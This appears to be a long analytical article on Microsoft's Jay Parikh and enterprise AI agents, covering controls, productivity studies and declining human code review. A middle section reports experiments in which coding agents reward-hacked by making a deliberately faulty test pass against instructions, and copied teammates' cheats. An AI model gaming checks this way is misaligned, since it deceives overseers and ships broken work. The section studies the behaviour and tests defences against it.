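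Microsoft also published the Agent Control Specification, an open standard for placing controls at five points: the input, the model, the agent's stored state, its tool calls and its output. The $200 rule would apply at the tool call. Microsoft calls the controls deterministic, but the standard also allows a model to act as judge at a checkpoint. That check would always run but might give different answers for the same input, which is another reason to keep payment limits in ordinary code.

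These tools mostly serve the developers of a particular agent. In his 2026 post, Parikh assigns the supervision of agents across a company to another product, Agent 365. Companies need this supervision more as agents become more permanent. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft presented an Autopilot feature for Copilot that can run recurring work with its own identity, memory and tools. Hinchcliffe asks who will check that work the next day, after the employee has closed the application.

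Nadella told the same conference that companies must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The payment limit does this, since the model proposes a refund and other software approves or rejects it. Microsoft wants to supply both the model and the software that controls it.

### Agents that check other agents

Some of Parikh's teams leave code checking to verification agents, but he doesn't think agents can work unsupervised. He told Analyse Asia's Bernard Leong that developers now spend more of their time on verification, and that he has to monitor delegated work in case it gets stuck or has lots of problems.

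Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran the best test of how this can go wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, stop and report the fault, or cheat by making the faulty test pass.

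When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's previous submission and whether the tests had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. After seeing an accepted cheat in the file, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

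Another experiment comes closer to Parikh's arrangement, because an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated, although it was nearly always labeled "rejected".

This is less damaging to Parikh's vision than it first appears. A reviewer that let through one cheat in 172 would probably stop nearly all of those 59 as well, so the main harm would be wasted work. Vaid's agents were also looking at a teammate's rejected code, whereas Parikh described agents that get their own faults back to fix. Relying only on automated tests for verification is more dangerous. The cheat will pass a faulty test, every other agent can see that it passed, and a team that doesn't read the code may never find out.

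Honest agents could reduce cheating by speaking up early. When the file carried no labels, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. When the file showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

The cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the new file was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new session for each job, as Foundry's hosted agents allow, may therefore be an easy precaution.

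In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on the second problem, so the cheating didn't always persist.

Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a company's refund agents will misbehave.

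They are a better guide to design. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before acceptance. Removing rejected work from the shared file might also help, though Vaid has not tested this. It would also make sense for a company choosing a model to test agents in the teams they will work in, because gpt-5.6-luna looked fairly trustworthy on its own.

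### The scope of Parikh's safety views

In his 2025 interviews, Parikh treats safety as a matter of security, compliance and reliability. He wants to know which agent did what, whether it had permission, and whether its work was correct. He told Berman that AI could break down established security conventions because it works very fast, is advancing quickly and learns along the way.

Berman's question on the subject was about attacks, such as stealing a model's weights, poisoning them or using AI to hack. It did not cover the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI or that AI could cause a catastrophe, so Parikh's answer does not show whether he is concerned about those risks.

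## Changing how a company works and measuring the result

A company can buy models, connectors and monitoring tools from Microsoft or one of its rivals, but Parikh thinks the company's own habits are harder to replace. He told the Madrona audience that AI is "way ahead" of the pace at which most enterprises can change their culture. He told Bernard Leong of Analyse Asia that executives who ask him for advice want to know how to change their people and processes, which "has nothing to do with the LLM".

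His example is a big bank where "somebody has to do 45 approvals" before software goes live. If the approvals happen one after another and each takes half a working day, they add 22.5 days to a project. Agents that cut the coding from ten days to five would shorten the project from 32.5 days to 27.5, or by 15%. If the bank instead automated 40 of the approvals and left the coding at ten days, the project would take 12.5 days, or 62% less time.

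Parikh put less weight on culture in May 2025, when he told reporters that "maybe 25% or 33%" of what Microsoft needed to gain speed was cultural and the rest was tools and infrastructure, according to Axios' *Microsoft's need for AI speed* (2025). Microsoft builds its own tools, so both views could be right. But blaming culture also suits a supplier, because it makes the customer responsible when the customer's agents don't produce good results.

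### Smaller teams and merged jobs

Parikh describes a *learning loop* in which an organisation releases a product, sees how customers react, changes the product and releases it again. The loop takes longer as the organisation gains people, customers and code. He wants to shorten it with small teams that combine several functions, understand the context of their work and have the authority to act. The teams should work in the same direction and share what they learn, but they don't have to move at the same pace.

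One argument for small teams is that they need less coordination. A team of six contains 15 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 30 contains 435. Agents let six people attempt more than they could before, but they shorten only part of the cycle of building a product and testing it with customers. A team can build a prototype overnight and still need weeks to find out whether customers will keep using it.

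As engineers' time shifts from writing code to specifying and verifying it, they can also keep several projects going at once, Parikh told Leong.

Parikh expects job functions to "collapse", by which he means merge, and calls this "a big reckoning". He hasn't said which jobs would merge or how many people companies would then need. At the summit, Somasegar recalled that Marco Argenti, Goldman Sachs's chief information officer, had put the gain from GitHub Copilot at 20–25% and planned to use it to do more work rather than to cut staff. Parikh said he agreed. But Microsoft laid off more than 6,000 people in May 2025, and Warren found many employees anxious about the company's direction, though he did not attribute the layoffs to agents.

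Merging jobs can also remove a safeguard. Banks often separate the person who makes a change from the person who approves it, to prevent fraud and mistakes. Software can take over an approval that only confirms a fact, such as whether the tests passed, but not one that exists so that a named person is accountable for the decision.

### Giving agents harder work

Parikh sorts people who use AI into two groups. Some are amazed when it summarises an email, and he tells them to delegate harder tasks to it. Others are frustrated that it can't do more, and he tells them to experiment with other models and learn to supply better context. He told Leong that if AI is failing at a task now, it will probably be able to do it "in a week or a month".

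METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has some of the best data for checking this. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

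At that rate, the horizon grows by about 5% in a week and 21% in a month. If agents can handle ten-hour tasks today, they would handle 12-hour tasks in a month and roughly 100-hour tasks in a year. Parikh's "week or a month" therefore holds only for tasks slightly too long for today's agents, though "a year" would hold for much longer ones. A company that needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time, instead of half the time, will have to wait longer.

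Models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to build, which Parikh leaves to people, is closer to this kind of work than to fixing a bug, so people may keep doing it for longer. A team can check his advice with little effort by saving the tasks its agents fail and rerunning them whenever a new model comes out.

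### Counting time instead of code

Parikh prefers to measure the time engineers get back for creative work rather than the share of code written by AI. His team tracks this through Engineering Thrive, an internal programme that Microsoft is extending across the company. He wants AI to reduce the time spent on meetings, upgrades, security fixes and other work that keeps existing products running.

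*EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's main measure of this kind, the Innovation Time Ratio. Microsoft subtracts the hours lost to things like incidents, failed builds and compliance tasks from an engineer's focus time, then divides the result by the hours in the working week. If an engineer has 22 hours of focus time in a 40-hour week and loses ten of them, 12 hours remain, or 30% of the week. Short surveys help correct the estimate.

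Faster coding alone saves developers limited time, so there is good reason to look beyond it. Houck and colleagues estimate that developers spend only about 15% of an average day writing new code, or 25–30% including testing and debugging. A tool that cuts the time for new code by 56%, the top of the range they cite, would free about 8% of the day. Even if it cut testing and debugging time by as much, it would free only 14–17%.

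But an engineer can spend 12 uninterrupted hours on a feature that nobody wants. Other work may also fill the time that AI frees. *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (Axios, 2026) describes an eight-month study of a technology company with about 200 workers, in which AI raised productivity rather than reducing the amount of work. The ratio could also make the way of working that Parikh recommends look better than it is. Four hours spent checking an agent's code might count as focus time even if the engineer finds it as tedious as the old upgrades.

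Engineering Thrive has other measures that should detect some of these problems. It tracks engineers' satisfaction and how long an idea takes to reach customers. It also counts "bad developer days", which are days when interruptions, incidents or slow builds pass a threshold. Houck and colleagues found that 52% of developer-days were bad. Switching between tasks counts towards a bad day, so an engineer who supervises several agents at once could gain creative time and still have more bad days.

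The programme's main quality measure, completed code changes per incident, is easier to misread now that agents write code. A team that completes 1,000 changes and has 50 incidents scores 20. If agents triple the changes and the incidents double, the score improves to 30 while customers suffer twice as many failures. Microsoft would also need to track the number of incidents and whether customers use what the engineers build.

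### The results Parikh cites

Parikh's favourite example is Singapore Airlines, which planned 11 weeks for a major change to its customer app. A team using GitHub Copilot finished in five. Parikh told Runtime that within about two months the team had also cleared its entire backlog of features and bugs, which he found more interesting than the faster project. Runtime disclosed that Microsoft had paid for its reporter's travel to the conference.

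This is one case, reported by the company that sells Copilot. The 11 weeks were an estimate of how long the project would have taken without AI, and if it would have taken eight, the saving was 38%. No similar team did the same work without Copilot, and Parikh says training and incentives also help make such results possible. A backlog can also shrink because a team drops old requests. Parikh conceded to Leong that saving so much time on a project is "not very common".

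In a leaked memo, Microsoft credited Foundry with a $337 million reduction in its cost of goods sold, the direct cost of supplying its products. This was a saving for Microsoft, not a return that customers earned on their agents.

Parikh told Warren in May 2025 that customers had spent a couple of years asking what they were getting for their money from chatbots, and that "frankly there was no ROI", or return on investment. He said people had only been experimenting tentatively and that much better models were now available. Eighteen months later, Bob O'Donnell wrote in TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) that stories had been circulating about companies disappointed by their returns on agents. He gave no figures, so this is weak evidence, but better models had apparently not ended the complaint.

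Microsoft has stronger evidence about its own engineers. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), a study by Microsoft employees, followed 16,223 of the company's engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. It counted completed *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes are added to the main version. It compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with weeks when the same engineer didn't use it, adjusting for time spent coding and browsing.

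Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks they used Copilot most, and 39% more in weeks of moderate use. The gain was largest for changes that touched seven or more files, so engineers weren't just cutting their work into smaller pieces. The study could not rule out that they turned to Copilot in weeks when their tasks suited it. It compares weeks within existing jobs, so it can't show whether merging functions or flattening teams would add anything.

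### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence, from a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, and the researchers regard it as close to an ideal setting.

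Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The rate barely changed when the goal was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing with use. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the code changes in each pull request also got larger.

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. To separate its effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer after adoption with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet started using AI, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that builds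 up over time.

The slow build-up supports Parikh's view that a company can't get the benefit just by buying tools. The results for old code fit his argument less well. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero. The established companies that he says must build agent factories own much of the world's old code. He told Leong that AI will help modernise code that is 10 or 20 years old, and it may yet do so. The newer repositories also used newer technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

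Managers gained the most, at 86%, apparently because some who had written little code began contributing again. This is a small example of the merging of functions that Parikh predicts.

Human review did not keep up with the extra output. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden collapse in quality, but that measure would not detect code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

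Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. That gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes. However, the human review rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators" fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

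The software company automated many of its approvals, as Parikh recommends, but did so while its reviewers were struggling to keep up. Parikh and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to set targets for the depth of review as well as for output. This advice matters more if agents learn to pass automated checks by cheating, as Vaid's did.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the April rate, a company with 1,000 developers would pay about $10 million a year, which is easy to justify if the extra changes are worth having.

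### From more code to more software

Pull requests are an early stage of software production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to finished releases, partly using Microsoft's usage data. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete and coding agents together increased commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but increased the number of projects developers worked on by only 50% and the number of releases they published by only 30%.

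Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people at later stages can't keep up. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for scarce human work. In a simplified, one-stage version of their model, let C be the amount of code and H the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1 and carrying equal weight. Output is then (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Tripling C raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If the company triples C and also gets 50% more out of H, output rises by 82%.

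This is the best support for Parikh's claim that the organisation matters more than the tool. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer's advice to managers is also close to Parikh's: use smaller teams, add people or training for the late stages of a project, and use AI to reduce red tape around approvals.

Even released software may not find users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months in any of them. That result may not carry over to an agent factory, which would mostly build software for a company's own staff and existing customers. But an insurer's claims agent would still have to settle claims better or more cheaply, which counts of commits and releases can't show.

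### The two-year prediction

Parikh told the 2025 summit that in two years the companies that "have figured this out will look entirely different". Those two years end in autumn 2027, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

Parikh's prediction will be hard to judge even in 2027, because he gave no test for it. If a company looks much the same by then, he can say it hasn't figured things out. A fairer check would compare companies that adopted agents early with how they worked in 2025, measuring how many job functions a typical release involves, how many approvals still need a person, and how long an idea takes to reach customers.

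The company that He and colleagues studied changed a lot in ten months. Its managers were writing code again, and AI reviewed more of its code changes than people did. But engineers still submitted pull requests, and their colleagues still approved most of them. A big bank with decades of old code and 45 approvals has more to change and probably less than a year to do it.
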